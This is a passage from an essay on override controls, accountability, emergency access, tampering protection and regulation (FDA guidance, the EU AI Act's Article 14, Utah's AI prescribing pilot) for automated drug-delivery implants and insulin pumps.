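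National bodies have responded differently. As James and colleagues summarise them, the Australian position draws "red lines" between clinical care, which doctors should provide, and technical support, which they should not. The Canadian position is to respect patients' choices but steer them towards approved systems. In the United Kingdom, doctors are expected to support the patient without taking responsibility for the technology. The British position seems the most useful, because a doctor who won't discuss the device can't help the patient plan for its failure. It still leaves open how much a doctor must understand about a device to support its user safely.

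The danger is clearest in hospital. Suppose a woman with a self-built insulin system is under anaesthetic for surgery, and only she knows how to suspend the system. A nurse notices her high glucose and injects insulin, unaware that the algorithm on her phone has already increased the pump's rate. Either response would be reasonable alone, but together they could cause severe hypoglycaemia.

James and colleagues propose deciding in advance who may give insulin, change settings or suspend the automation, and recording this in the patient's record. They say the hospital should also define when staff will confirm a sensor reading with a blood test and when they will switch to the hospital's own insulin treatment. This treats control of the algorithm like authority to order a medicine. The proposal is sensible, but it comes from a position paper, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces errors.

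Free software doesn't in itself cause the problem. In 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, which grew out of an algorithm that users had developed. Its code is still largely public, but an organisation is now responsible for documentation, updates and safety. An implant from a large company could lose that protection if the company stopped supporting it. James and colleagues suggest that manufacturers who abandon a device should release its safety-critical code. That would help only if someone competent maintained the code, since few patients could safely do this for their own implanted pump.

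### Who answers for an override, or for the lack of one

Kellmeyer and colleagues describe an "accountability gap" in devices that make decisions automatically. Their main example is an implant that stimulates the brain to prevent epileptic seizures. Kellmeyer extends the concern to intelligent insulin pumps in *Mind the accountability gap*. If such a device fails badly, the patient, doctor, programmer, company and regulator may each have contributed, and it may be hard to hold any of them responsible.

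The brain implant could work silently or show the patient their seizure risk as a traffic light. A patient who sees red can, for example, climb down from a ladder. The light gives patients more control, but Kellmeyer and colleagues point out that it also gives them more responsibility, because they can now be at fault for ignoring it. A patient with the silent version has accepted the general risks of the implant and isn't accountable for a particular seizure. Similarly, a patient with a defibrillator isn't accountable for a false shock they couldn't prevent. In observational studies, up to 13% of patients with defibrillators received unnecessary shocks.

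This could lead companies to add a control mainly to shift the blame. A ten-second warning on a phone could make a sleeping naloxone user look responsible for a dose they never had a real chance to cancel. People should therefore be held responsible for failing to override only if their override passed the five-part usability test. Clinicians and relatives should be held responsible only if they had also taken on a duty to monitor the device.

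Learning algorithms make it harder to assign blame. Kellmeyer and colleagues argue that a system has a degree of autonomy if even its engineers can't fully predict what it will do. They also consider the reply that engineers remain responsible because they chose how much freedom to give the system. That reply is convincing for drug implants, because an engineer who can't predict a particular dose can still set the largest dose the pump will deliver.

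The table gives a rough idea of who should answer first in some typical cases. These are moral judgements, and a court might decide differently.

| What happens | Who should answer first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient takes only permitted boluses and stops breathing | The clinician who set the limits | The patient followed the rules |
| A trained, alert user suspends insulin, ignores repeated warnings and develops ketoacidosis | The user | They knew the danger and could restart the pump |
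| A user presses "stop", but the pump never receives the command | The manufacturer | The control didn't work |
| A clinic that monitors a pump receives an alarm and nobody responds | The clinic | It had accepted the duty to respond |
| A nurse gives insulin without knowing that an algorithm is also dosing | The hospital | It hadn't decided who controlled the dose |

Changing a device may move responsibility to the person who changed it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics suggests that users who modify an implant against the manufacturer's instructions might be liable, while the manufacturer might be liable if a security flaw lets someone else interfere with it. Both could apply to the same device, and the user may have modified it because the approved version worked poorly for them.

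None of this can be applied without a reliable record. If a patient is found unconscious beside an insulin pump, investigators need to know what the sensor showed, what command the algorithm issued, who pressed which buttons, and whether the pump carried out the command. They can't tell a harmful override from a harmful algorithm if the log records only the dose. The patient should be able to see the record too, since it may be the only evidence that they tried to stop the pump.

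## Emergency access and protection from tampering

Suppose an ambulance brings an unconscious man to a small hospital. He is breathing slowly, and a doctor can feel a spinal pump under the skin of his abdomen. The hospital has no programmer for the pump, and nobody knows which drug it contains or which clinic looks after him. If the drug is morphine, the doctor should probably stop the pump. If it is baclofen, he may also have had too much, but leaving the pump off could put him into dangerous withdrawal within a day.

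A pump that accepted commands from any hospital's equipment would let an emergency doctor do more, but it would also let anyone else who got hold of that equipment send it commands. *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) described this tension between security and safety as wireless implants were spreading. *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) set out three requirements: the patient's own clinic should always be able to change the settings, staff at other hospitals should be able to do so in an emergency, and nobody else should be able to change the settings or read the data. The last two conflict because an implant has no simple way to tell an unfamiliar doctor from anyone else.

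Without the device used to program the pump, emergency staff can still support a patient's breathing, try naloxone, and stop most implanted pumps by emptying the reservoir through a needle. But they can't find out which drug the pump contains or how fast it is running, and they can't restart it at a suitable rate.

An implanted pump could let anyone who holds a reader against the patient's skin see the drug, its concentration, the current rate and the clinic's phone number, while still requiring authorization to change the settings. The patient would lose some privacy, because strangers could read this information too.

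### Six ways to grant access

Most proposals come from research on pacemakers and defibrillators. The last column of the table is a judgement about how well each would carry over to a drug pump.

| Scheme | Who can use it | What it needs | How it fails | Fit for a drug pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical proximity | Anyone who can hold equipment against the patient | Compatible equipment at every hospital | The hospital lacks the equipment, or someone at home misuses it | Good for reading settings and making small changes |
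| Carried code | Anyone who finds it | A bracelet, card or tattoo, plus a programmer | Loss, damage or theft | Useful as a backup |
| Protective wristband | Anyone with a programmer, once the band is off | A charged band that the patient always wears | The patient stops wearing it and the pump stays open | Poor without dose limits |
| Magnet | Anyone with a magnet | A magnetic switch built into the pump | Accidental use, or an unexpected effect on the pump | Only for a brief, limited change |
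| Logged emergency access | Anyone with a programmer who identifies themselves | A reliable record and someone to review it | The review comes after the harm | Good for limited changes by hospital staff |
| Remote authorisation | Staff whom the manufacturer approves | A connection, people on call and the patient's identity | An outage, a break-in or the company's closure | Useful for larger changes, with a local backup |

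Most of these schemes give emergency staff permission to access the implant but not the equipment they need to do so. A bracelet with the right password would not have helped the man in the example, because the hospital had no device to enter it into. The magnet is an exception because it is itself the equipment, but it can do very little.

Denning and colleagues argue that an implant need not resist someone who has prolonged physical control of the patient, since that person could harm the patient in other ways. This is the main argument for relying on proximity to control access. It is weaker for drug pumps, because a hostile partner may have hours of access every night and the effects of a changed dose can look like illness. Skin contact should therefore unlock only changes that would be tolerable if a hostile person made them.

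While the patient wears the wristband, the implant accepts commands only from authorised equipment. Once the band is off, the implant accepts commands from any programming device, so losing the band in an accident doesn't lock doctors out. However, the patient has to keep the band charged, and anyone can take it off while the patient is asleep.

Implanted defibrillators are designed to suspend their shocks when a magnet is held over them, but drug pumps have no common response to magnets. An MRI scanner's magnet stops the motor of a SynchroMed pump, but it can open both valves of a Prometra pump and release the drug. A handheld magnet is much weaker and may not affect either pump. A doctor who tried one on an unidentified pump could not predict the result, so designers would have to add and test a magnetic switch before staff could rely on a magnet to override a pump.

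With logged emergency access, staff can bypass the usual password if they give their name and a reason. The pump records what they do, and the patient's clinic reviews the record afterwards. This should discourage misuse by a nurse whose employer can check the log, but it would do little to stop a stranger with a stolen programming device. The review also cannot undo a dose that has already been given.

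Remote authorisation lets someone check who is requesting a change before it happens. But the man in the example has no identification, so the manufacturer may be unable to find his record. The pump's security also depends on the manufacturer's. In a bulletin about one of its patient monitors, updated in May 2026, Medtronic (2025) mentions a separate event in which someone gained unauthorised access to company systems. Even if that event affected no implants, a system that can authorise changes to thousands of pumps would be a valuable target.

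### What patients and staff will accept

Denning and colleagues interviewed 13 patients with pacemakers or defibrillators at a Boston clinic. They showed the patients mock-ups of eight access schemes and asked which they liked, disliked and would choose. Eleven patients gave usable ratings. A partly overlapping team (Denning, Kramer and colleagues, 2014, in *CPS*) presented six schemes to 24 people who work with cardiac implants, mostly doctors and nurses.

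| Scheme | Patients who liked it | Patients who disliked it | Professionals who liked it | Professionals who disliked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracelet engraved with a password | 0% | 27% | 29% | 46% |
| Password tattoo visible under ultraviolet light | 18% | 27% | 17% | 54% |
| Wristband with an alarm and emergency calls | 45% | 27% | 58% | 17% |
| Equipment held against the body | 27% | 0% | 38% | 25% |
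| Implant that opens access when it detects an emergency | 27% | 18% | 38% | 42% |
| Central database of temporary passwords | Not asked | Not asked | 38% | 21% |

Both groups liked the wristband most, but the patients probably didn't like it for its security. It sounded an alarm to warn of strong magnets and called 911 in a cardiac emergency. None of the patients liked a plain wristband with the same access control. If a drug pump needs an external key, designers could build it into something the patient already wants to carry, such as a handset for requesting extra doses.

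Patients also had objections that an engineer might not anticipate. One participant, who was Jewish, associated a tattooed code with concentration camps and said a bracelet would make them "feel like an invalid". The researchers had doubts about including tattoos, but colleagues in computer security had repeatedly suggested them. Some patients disliked the implant that opened itself in an emergency because it would do so without telling them, and others because it had no manual override.

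Professionals worried that an implant designed to open access when it detects an emergency would misjudge what counts as one. The problem would be worse for a closed-loop drug pump, because a faulty sensor could both cause an overdose and hide it, so access would stay closed when staff most needed it. A tamperer who caused an emergency would also open the pump to further commands.

Ten of the 12 patients who gave a clear answer said they were not concerned about someone changing their settings without permission, yet seven of nine wanted some kind of security protection for future implants. Seven of ten were not concerned that staff might be unable to change the settings in an emergency, although several worried when they examined the mock-ups that a hospital might not have the right scanner or reader.

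No scheme satisfied all 11 patients, but nine would have at least one option they liked if they could choose between the alarm wristband, the proximity device and the ultraviolet tattoo. However, more options would give emergency staff more to recognise, and Denning and colleagues note that speed of use directly affects safety. Using the same emergency method on every pump, with optional extras for the patient's own use, would avoid some of that confusion.

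These are small studies of cardiac patients, whose average age was 68, and the later workshops included only one emergency physician and one anaesthetist. People with a morphine pump may worry more about theft or about a relative changing the dose, but nobody appears to have asked them.

### Security recalls of insulin pumps

The official warnings about drug delivery concern worn insulin pumps. In August 2018, Medtronic began recalling optional remote controllers that it had distributed since 1999 for two families of pumps. The recall covered 31,310 controllers in the United States. FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Remote Controllers Used with Paradigm and 508 MiniMed Insulin Pumps* puts the recall in the agency's most serious class. Medtronic (2018) first told owners how to turn off the remote bolus feature when they weren't using it. It later told all users to stop using the controllers and return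 them.

In June 2019 the FDA warned that an unauthorised person nearby could change the settings of certain Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps to deliver too much insulin or none (*Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, 2019). About 4,000 US patients were using the affected models, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2019). Medtronic couldn't fix these models with an update, so it offered replacements. In 2022 the FDA issued a similar alert about Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series. The AHA reported no known cases of misuse either time.

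The FDA knew of no patient harmed through the flaw in the 2019 pumps. This is only partly reassuring, because the agency probably would not hear of every case. Low glucose is common in people who take insulin, and few would suspect a stranger of causing it. Even if the agency had heard of every case, finding none among 4,000 people would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,300.

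While users waited for a replacement, the FDA told them to watch for alerts, monitor their glucose and immediately cancel any bolus they had not intended. The patient's override was therefore part of the defence against tampering. This defence works for someone who is awake and notices the bolus. A stop control on the pump itself would be safer than one that uses the same wireless link as the intruder.

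The recall also shows that a security flaw can give some users control they want. Many of the older pumps were popular with people who built their own automated systems, because those pumps accepted commands from software that Medtronic had not supplied. A more secure replacement protected its owner from strangers but could also prevent the owner from using their chosen algorithm.

### Why "easy to stop" is not always safe

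One compromise is to make reducing a dose easier than increasing it. Anyone at the bedside could pause the pump, but only someone with credentials could raise the rate. This works reasonably well for morphine, because an overdose is more dangerous than an unnecessary pause.

With a baclofen pump, the same rule would give a tamperer the more dangerous control, which is the ability to stop it. Stopping the pump requires no skill or knowledge of the dose, and the first symptoms may appear hours after the tamperer has left. Insulin pumps fall between the two, because stopping one is dangerous only if the pause is long.

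Unwanted stops can cause serious harm, as a recent recall unrelated to security shows. Some of Tandem's Mobi insulin pumps, which are worn on the body, detected blockages that did not exist and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). A stop command that anyone could send, and that lasted until the patient responded, would create the same danger.

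The easy direction should therefore depend on the drug.

| Drug | Change open to anyone at the bedside | Change that needs credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Morphine | Pause, with an alarm | Any increase, or a restart after a long pause |
| Insulin | Pause for a limited time, then return to the basal rate | Extra doses or a longer pause |
| Baclofen | Return to the clinician's stored rate, or make a small temporary reduction | Stopping, or any rate above the stored one |
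| Treprostinil | Return to the established rate | Stopping or a large increase |
| Naloxone | Release one dose | Turning off overdose detection |

Unlike with most drugs, a bystander who finds someone unconscious needs to be able to make the implant release more naloxone. This access can be abused, because an unwanted dose can put a person dependent on opioids into sudden withdrawal. The implant should allow one release, then require a new sign of overdose or an authorised person before releasing more.

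Emergency staff can't be expected to remember this table. A better design would give every pump the same emergency command and let the clinician who fills the pump choose what the command does. A doctor could then send it without knowing what was in the reservoir, and a morphine pump would pause while a baclofen pump returned to its stored rate. The clinician would have to update the setting whenever the drug changed. Some spinal pumps contain a mixture of an opioid and baclofen, and there may be no simple setting that is safe for those patients.

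Time limits also need a cap on repetition. If anyone can pause an insulin pump for an hour, someone could do so 24 times a day. Allowing only one such pause every six hours limits the loss to four hours of background insulin a day, spread out. If the easy command on a baclofen pump can cut the rate by 20% for 12 hours, once a day, repeated misuse can remove at most 10% of the daily dose (0.20 × 12/24). A clinician can judge in advance whether a particular patient would tolerate that reduction.

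### Limiting what a misused control can do

Dose limits protect against a stranger in the same way as they protect against a software fault, because the pump refuses the excess whatever its source. For insulin, the most extra drug that a tamperer can deliver is the smaller of two amounts:

extra drug = min[(maximum rate − usual rate) × hours unnoticed, limit on total extra drug]

If a pump has a usual rate of 0.8 units an hour and a maximum of 4, the rate limit alone allows (4 − 0.8) × 3 = 9.6 extra units over three hours if nobody notices. If each unit lowers the person's glucose by 2 mmol/L, that could easily kill them. A separate limit of 2 extra units would limit the fall to about 4 mmol/L, which is still dangerous for someone who starts at 6 mmol/L but much easier to survive.

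A dose limit is of little use if the same login can change both the limit and the dose. Changing the limit should require a stronger check, such as approval from a second clinician or equipment in contact with the patient's skin. A baclofen pump also needs a minimum rate that an ordinary command can't go below.

Tight limits can stop a pump from delivering a dose that a patient needs in an emergency. A patient whose pain suddenly worsens, for example, may need far more than the usual dose of morphine. Staff could give other drugs while they obtained authorisation for the higher dose, so the pump's limits can be tighter where a good treatment can be given without the pump.

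### Control over the internet

In a test reported in 2026, a researcher in Chicago sent commands to a wireless brain implant in a laboratory in Daejeon, South Korea. The device, RAPIDO, comes from a team at Yonsei University and KAIST, a Korean research university. KAIST's *Neural Implant in Korea Remotely Controlled from the United States* describes a unit the size of a sugar cube with a refillable drug reservoir, a small pump and a light for stimulating modified brain cells. The team published the work in *Science Advances* in July.

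The command travelled 10,596 km over the internet to a computer in the Korean laboratory, which relayed it to the implant by radio. The system responded in about 109 milliseconds on average, according to *A Brain Implant in Korea Was Just Controlled From The US* (Öz, 2026). In separate experiments, the implant delivered different doses of cocaine into the rats' brains, and their movement changed with the dose. The effects were repeatable up to four weeks after surgery.

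For a drug override, a tenth of a second is negligible compared with the minutes it takes for someone to notice a problem and for a change in dose to take effect. More importantly, the person giving the dose no longer has to be near the patient or have special equipment there. If an ordinary phone could serve as the relay, the unconscious man's own clinic might read and reprogramme his pump from another city. That would solve the problem of the missing programmer, which most access schemes leave unsolved.

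Remote access would let someone tamper with an implant without being near the patient. A tamperer who has to stand beside a patient can reach only one person at a time and risks being seen, while a flaw in an internet service could expose every patient connected to it. Remote access should therefore be off by default, and someone at the bedside should have to turn it on for each session.

Remote control also adds links that can fail. If the internet connection, the relay and the radio each work 99% of the time and fail independently, all three work at once about 97% of the time (0.99³), so remote control is unavailable for a total of about 11 days a year. The system therefore still needs a bedside control that uses none of these links. If remote and bedside commands conflict, the bedside command should normally take priority, because the person giving it can see whether the patient is breathing.

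The Chicago test didn't examine such conflicts. RAPIDO carries out commands and preset schedules but doesn't choose doses by sensing the animal's condition. KAIST expects later devices to combine sensing with AI. Jae-Woong Jeong, who led the study, regards RAPIDO as a research platform for now. Öz lists fail-safe controls among the features that would still need testing in a clinical version.

### When the manufacturer stops supporting the device

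An override can stop working while the pump continues to dose as before. If a phone update breaks the app, the patient may lose their pause button. If the last compatible programming device fails, the clinic can no longer change the rate. If the manufacturer authorises emergency access through its own servers, shutting those servers down locks out every hospital at once.

Manufacturers have already stopped supporting some implants. Second Sight ended support for its retinal implants around 2020, leaving hundreds of people without a reliable source of repairs or parts. Medtronic stopped making its implanted insulin pump, and Flowonix chose not to update some older Prometra pumps with a known defect. Neither decision switched off pumps already in use, but both left patients dependent on ageing devices.

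In 2026, spinal pumps are still on sale, but implanted insulin pumps remain in only limited use in Europe, and Portal Diabetes has not yet begun its own trials. A patient who receives any of these pumps relies on a company to maintain the controls for years and to supply a replacement when the battery runs out.

Replacing an implant requires surgery, unlike exchanging the insulin pumps recalled in 2019, so makers of implants need to plan for the end of support before the first implantation. Updates can be slow even when a company is active. Medtronic published its bulletin on the patient monitor's flaws in July 2025 and released the final fixes more than nine months later.

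If a spinal pump still runs but nobody can reprogramme it, a clinician has one crude way to change the dose:

daily dose = flow per day × drug concentration

Clinicians can lower the dose from a fixed-rate pump by refilling it with a weaker solution. A pump fixed at 0.5 mL a day with baclofen at 2,000 micrograms per mL delivers 1,000 micrograms daily, and refilling it at 1,600 micrograms per mL cuts that to 800. The change is slow because the old solution has to clear from the tubing first, and each adjustment requires another needle puncture. But it allows a gradual reduction before the battery fails, which is much safer for a baclofen patient than an abrupt stop. It would not work for a closed-loop pump whose algorithm increased the flow to compensate, so such a pump needs a fixed-rate mode that staff can select without the manufacturer's help.

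James and colleagues propose that departing manufacturers release their safety-critical code, which would help engineers build a replacement programmer. But the code is not enough if the pump accepts only commands that carry the company's secret digital key. Publishing the key would restore access for clinics but also give access to everyone else. It would be safer for the company to deposit the keys and a working programmer with an independent body, which would release them to named clinics if support ended.

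Someone would then have to take over the pump's security. James and colleagues observe that people with self-built insulin systems handle all security themselves, so a delayed update or a well-meant change to the settings can become the main threat. A clinic that took over an abandoned pump would be in a similar position. It would need money and technical staff as well as the keys, and the patient should know before surgery who has agreed to provide them.

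## What regulators require

Neither the United States nor the European Union currently requires every automatic drug implant to have a stop button. The US FDA judges each device separately and advises manufacturers to let a person take over safely. From 2 August 2028, EU law will require devices to allow human intervention, but only if their dosing software counts as high-risk AI. Both leave manufacturers to determine which kind of override is safe for each drug.

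### The FDA's advice on closed-loop devices

The main US document is the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which covers many kinds of closed-loop devices, including insulin systems, ventilators and anaesthesia machines.

The FDA recommends that when a fault puts an automatic drug-dispensing device into its fallback mode, nothing impede the user from safely taking over. If the fallback relies on a person, the manufacturer should consider how quickly that person can react, whether they can reach the controls, and what training they need. So an implant that sounds an alarm and waits is acceptable only if the patient can wake up, find the handset and act before harm occurs.

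In the FDA's example of a fallback, a device whose sensor becomes disconnected can switch to open loop and keep delivering the drug at a predetermined rate while it alerts the user. It should show why it switched, how much drug it has delivered, how the patient's vital signs have changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. If a nurse has injected insulin by hand, for example, the algorithm could then account for the injection when it calculates the next dose.

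The FDA also wants clear conditions for entering and leaving automatic mode. The device should enter it only when it has enough information about the patient, and when it leaves, it should give the user what they need to take over.

Dose constraints can include a maximum rate, a limit on how fast the rate changes, and a cap on the total dose, counting drug that the body has not yet responded to. They can also include minimums; the FDA gives the example of an anaesthesia machine that should never deliver a gas mixture with less than 21% oxygen. A minimum rate on a baclofen pump would follow the same principle.

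Successful automatic control can hide that a patient is getting worse. The device may keep a measurement steady by changing the dose, so the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds. For example, if a patient is bleeding internally, a pump may keep their blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug that raises it, and only the rising dose shows that something is wrong. The FDA therefore recommends displaying current and past doses, and warning the user if the device has run at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target. An implant has no screen, so the patient's handset or the clinic would have to show these doses and warnings.

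The device should log mode changes, how many times clinicians intervened, and everything users entered. The labelling should state who can see the log.

The most demanding recommendation is that, if the instructions rely on a user to recognise danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is adequate protection. A line in the manual telling patients to suspend the pump when they feel unwell would not be enough. The FDA notes that simulations may miss errors caused by automation, such as complacency and automation bias, so some tests may have to take place during real use. It also suggests letting trainees experience automation failures in practice sessions.

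These are recommendations, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. They also only partly cover active implants, because the FDA does not address further issues such as long-term use. This is a large omission because a pump may run for seven years, and in that time its sensor drifts and the patient ages.

The FDA also gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. It asks manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it and whether the training data represent the intended patients, and to discuss their test plans with the agency. Its advice is therefore least specific for learned models, even though they are among the hardest for a patient to second-guess.

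### Standards and binding US rules

The FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers in medical equipment, for many of the details. The standard covers fallback modes, alarms, logs, usability and the disturbances a controller has to withstand. The FDA takes its definition of a fallback mode from it. Manufacturers may also use an equivalent development method.

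IEC 60601-1-10 does not fit implants well because it supplements IEC 60601-1, which excludes the implanted parts of active implants. Implantable infusion pumps have their own standard, ISO 14708-4. A manufacturer can use the closed-loop methods from IEC 60601-1-10 but would have to deal separately with problems specific to implants, such as making a control work through the skin.

When the FDA authorised Control-IQ in 2019, it created a category for insulin-dosing algorithms that read glucose and send commands to a compatible pump. Devices in this category must meet "special controls", which are legally binding conditions for that type of device. Among other things, the manufacturer must show that treatment remains safe when the algorithm loses its connection to the pump. The regulation suggests returning to a preprogrammed safe rate as one way to do this. The algorithm must also record its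 commands and the pump's confirmations, which would show whether a wearer's "suspend" command reached the pump.

A US manufacturer can leave out a particular override if it satisfies the FDA that the device is safe enough without it. In 2023, for example, the FDA cleared the iLet, whose users can't order a correction dose.

A fully automatic drug implant would probably need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route to market. The agency could refuse to approve a pump with no workable override, even though no general rule requires one. Manufacturers must also follow quality rules for designing and checking their devices. Since February 2026, these rules have been based on the international standard ISO 13485.

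Under a 2022 US law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise future changes to a device's algorithm along with the device. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes, how it will test them and what effect they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a plan might allow the maker of an insulin pump to retrain the model that forecasts glucose but not to raise the maximum dose.

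A plan for software updates should cover the override as well as the algorithm's accuracy. If an update lets the pump raise the dose faster, patients have less time to respond, and earlier tests of whether they can respond in time may no longer apply. The FDA's closed-loop guidance recommends including procedures for checking every mode and safety feature after a software update. In a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, the agency also proposed that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after sale, since a model can become less accurate as patients or sensors change.

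Cybersecurity has been a legal condition of approval since March 2023. Manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet must plan how to find and fix security flaws, supply updates, and list the software components they use. The FDA counts devices with Bluetooth or the short-range inductive links common in implants as able to connect. The duty to supply updates addresses the problem with the insulin pumps that Medtronic recalled in 2019 and couldn't fix with software. But the law has no specific rule on how an unfamiliar hospital should get access to the device in an emergency.

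### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places active implants in its highest risk class, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess them before sale. A drug-delivery device must maintain the set dose accurately, prevent or indicate dangerous delivery errors, and reduce the risks from any single fault. The regulation has no general requirement for a stop control.

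The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Under the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For a drug implant, the useful powers are those that can be used before the drug is delivered.

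Whether Article 14 applies to an implant depends first on whether its software legally counts as AI. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. It would probably exclude a fixed threshold, and perhaps a PID controller, but it would cover a model trained on patient data. Model predictive control is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists systems based on "search and optimisation" among AI technologies, and a predictive controller searches for the best dosing plan. Two pumps could therefore deliver the same drug with the same dangers, but only one would have to comply with Article 14.

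The AI must also be a safety component of the product or a regulated product itself, and the product must need assessment by an outside body. The July amendments exclude AI used only for automation or convenience unrelated to safety. AI whose failure would endanger health still counts as a safety component, so a dosing algorithm that can order a fatal dose counts even if its manufacturer describes it as automation or convenience.

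Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't clearly entitle patients to a control for overriding their implant. Manufacturers have duties towards "deployers", which the Act defines as people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. On a narrow reading, a manufacturer could comply by giving the clinic a device programmer and the patient nothing. This would be hard to defend for an insulin implant, because oversight has to suit the risks and the setting, and a clinic can't respond to every fall in glucose at night. But the patient would have to argue from proportionality rather than rely on an explicit right.

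The high-risk rules were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, lawmakers also rejected a proposal to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the Act, although they did move machinery there. Under that proposal, Article 14 would have applied to medical devices only through later changes to medical device law. Instead, manufacturers will have to comply with both the Act and the Medical Device Regulation, and the assessment under the Regulation will include the AI requirements.

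Some of the overlap between the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation may still disappear. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where it will limit AI Act requirements because product law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit Article 14, which would be reasonable for risk controls that the two laws share, but the Medical Device Regulation has no obvious equivalent to the power to interrupt an AI system.

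Older designs will be exempt for much longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells even one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A patient could receive an exempt pump in 2030 and still have it in 2037, when its seven-year battery runs out. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to delay improvements, because a better override might count as a significant change and make the whole system subject to the Act.

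### A stop button on a baclofen pump

A future baclofen pump might adjust its dose using a trained model. Its manufacturer could read the phrase "stop button" literally and add a control that shuts off the drug. This would be dangerous, because baclofen withdrawal can kill. It would also comply poorly with Article 14, which requires the system to halt in a safe state and is meant to reduce risks to health.

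The more sensible reading is that the button must stop the AI while the pump continues at a rate a clinician has chosen. The words "or a similar procedure" allow this reading. No court can have ruled on it for an implant, because the rule doesn't apply to implants yet.

| What the button does | What the patient then receives | Is this a safe state for baclofen? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the pump | Almost no drug | No, unless the patient has had too much |
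| Stops the algorithm and keeps its last rate | Whatever the algorithm last chose | Only if that rate was right |
| Stops the algorithm and returns to the stored rate | A dose that a clinician approved | Usually |
| Stops the algorithm and moves to the stored rate in steps | A gradual change to the approved dose | Usually, and preferable if the algorithm had raised the dose far above the stored rate for a long time |

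The last row matters when the stored rate is out of date. Suppose a clinician stored 400 micrograms a day and the algorithm has gradually raised the dose to 600. Returning to the stored rate immediately would cut the dose by a third, which could bring back severe spasticity if the patient had become used to the higher dose. But if the increase was the error, a slow reduction would prolong an overdose, so the clinician should decide in advance how the pump makes the change.

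Stopping the algorithm also doesn't stop a pump from delivering more than the algorithm orders, so clinicians need a separate way to stop the flow, with treatment for withdrawal ready. The two controls should have different names, because a patient who presses a button marked "stop" may believe that the drug has stopped and wait to see if they feel better instead of calling an ambulance. "Return to clinic dose" would be a clearer label for the button that stops the algorithm.

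A notified body that checks only whether the pump has a stop button could approve a dangerous design. It should also check how much drug the patient will receive in the hour and the day after someone presses the button.

### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

The FDA and the EU set conditions for a device before it goes on sale. Utah is trying a different approach with software that prescribes acne treatments, gradually reducing human review as the software is used. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its app examines photographs of a patient's face and their medical history, then chooses from eight creams and gels.

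HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The physician therefore starts in the loop, reviewing prescriptions before they take effect, and then moves onto the loop, reviewing them afterward. The later reviews can't stop those prescriptions, but they may reveal an error that affects other patients.

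How well the final stage works depends on how common an error is. If reviewers choose 10% of prescriptions at random, the chance that they see at least one of n faulty prescriptions is

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that spot checks catch at least one faulty prescription is 10% if there is one, 41% if there are five and 90% if there are 22. Spot checks are therefore a reasonable way to find a recurring software fault, but they protect individual patients poorly. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent before the acne pilot began, criticised staged designs in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

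Several features of the pilot would suit an implant. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours and report how often the AI agrees with the reviewing physicians. The pilot also excludes people at higher risk, such as those who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews, which gives some protection against a company evaluating its own system.

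An implant could go through stages similar to those in Utah. At first, the algorithm would calculate doses without delivering them, while the pump followed the clinician's programme and the clinic compared the two. The algorithm could then make small changes within tight limits, and the clinic could widen those limits if the results were good. Each new patient should start at the first stage, because people respond differently to the same dose. In Utah, the stages depend on the total number of patients, so the 501st patient gets much less review than the first, although the AI has no more information about that patient's skin than it had about the first patient's.

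Patient counts are also a weak basis for trusting a device that can kill. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 such patients, about 0.6%. That may be acceptable when the usual side effects are redness and peeling, but not when the harm is a fatal overdose. Clinics should loosen their review of an implant only when its results meet a safety target set in advance, and tighten it again if the results get worse.

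No one could review every dose beforehand, because an insulin pump makes 288 decisions a day, which comes to 28,800 for 100 patients. For an implant, the clinician's choice of dose limits takes the place of the physician's advance review. Reviewing logs afterwards would help improve those limits, but someone would still have to be able to intervene in the meantime.

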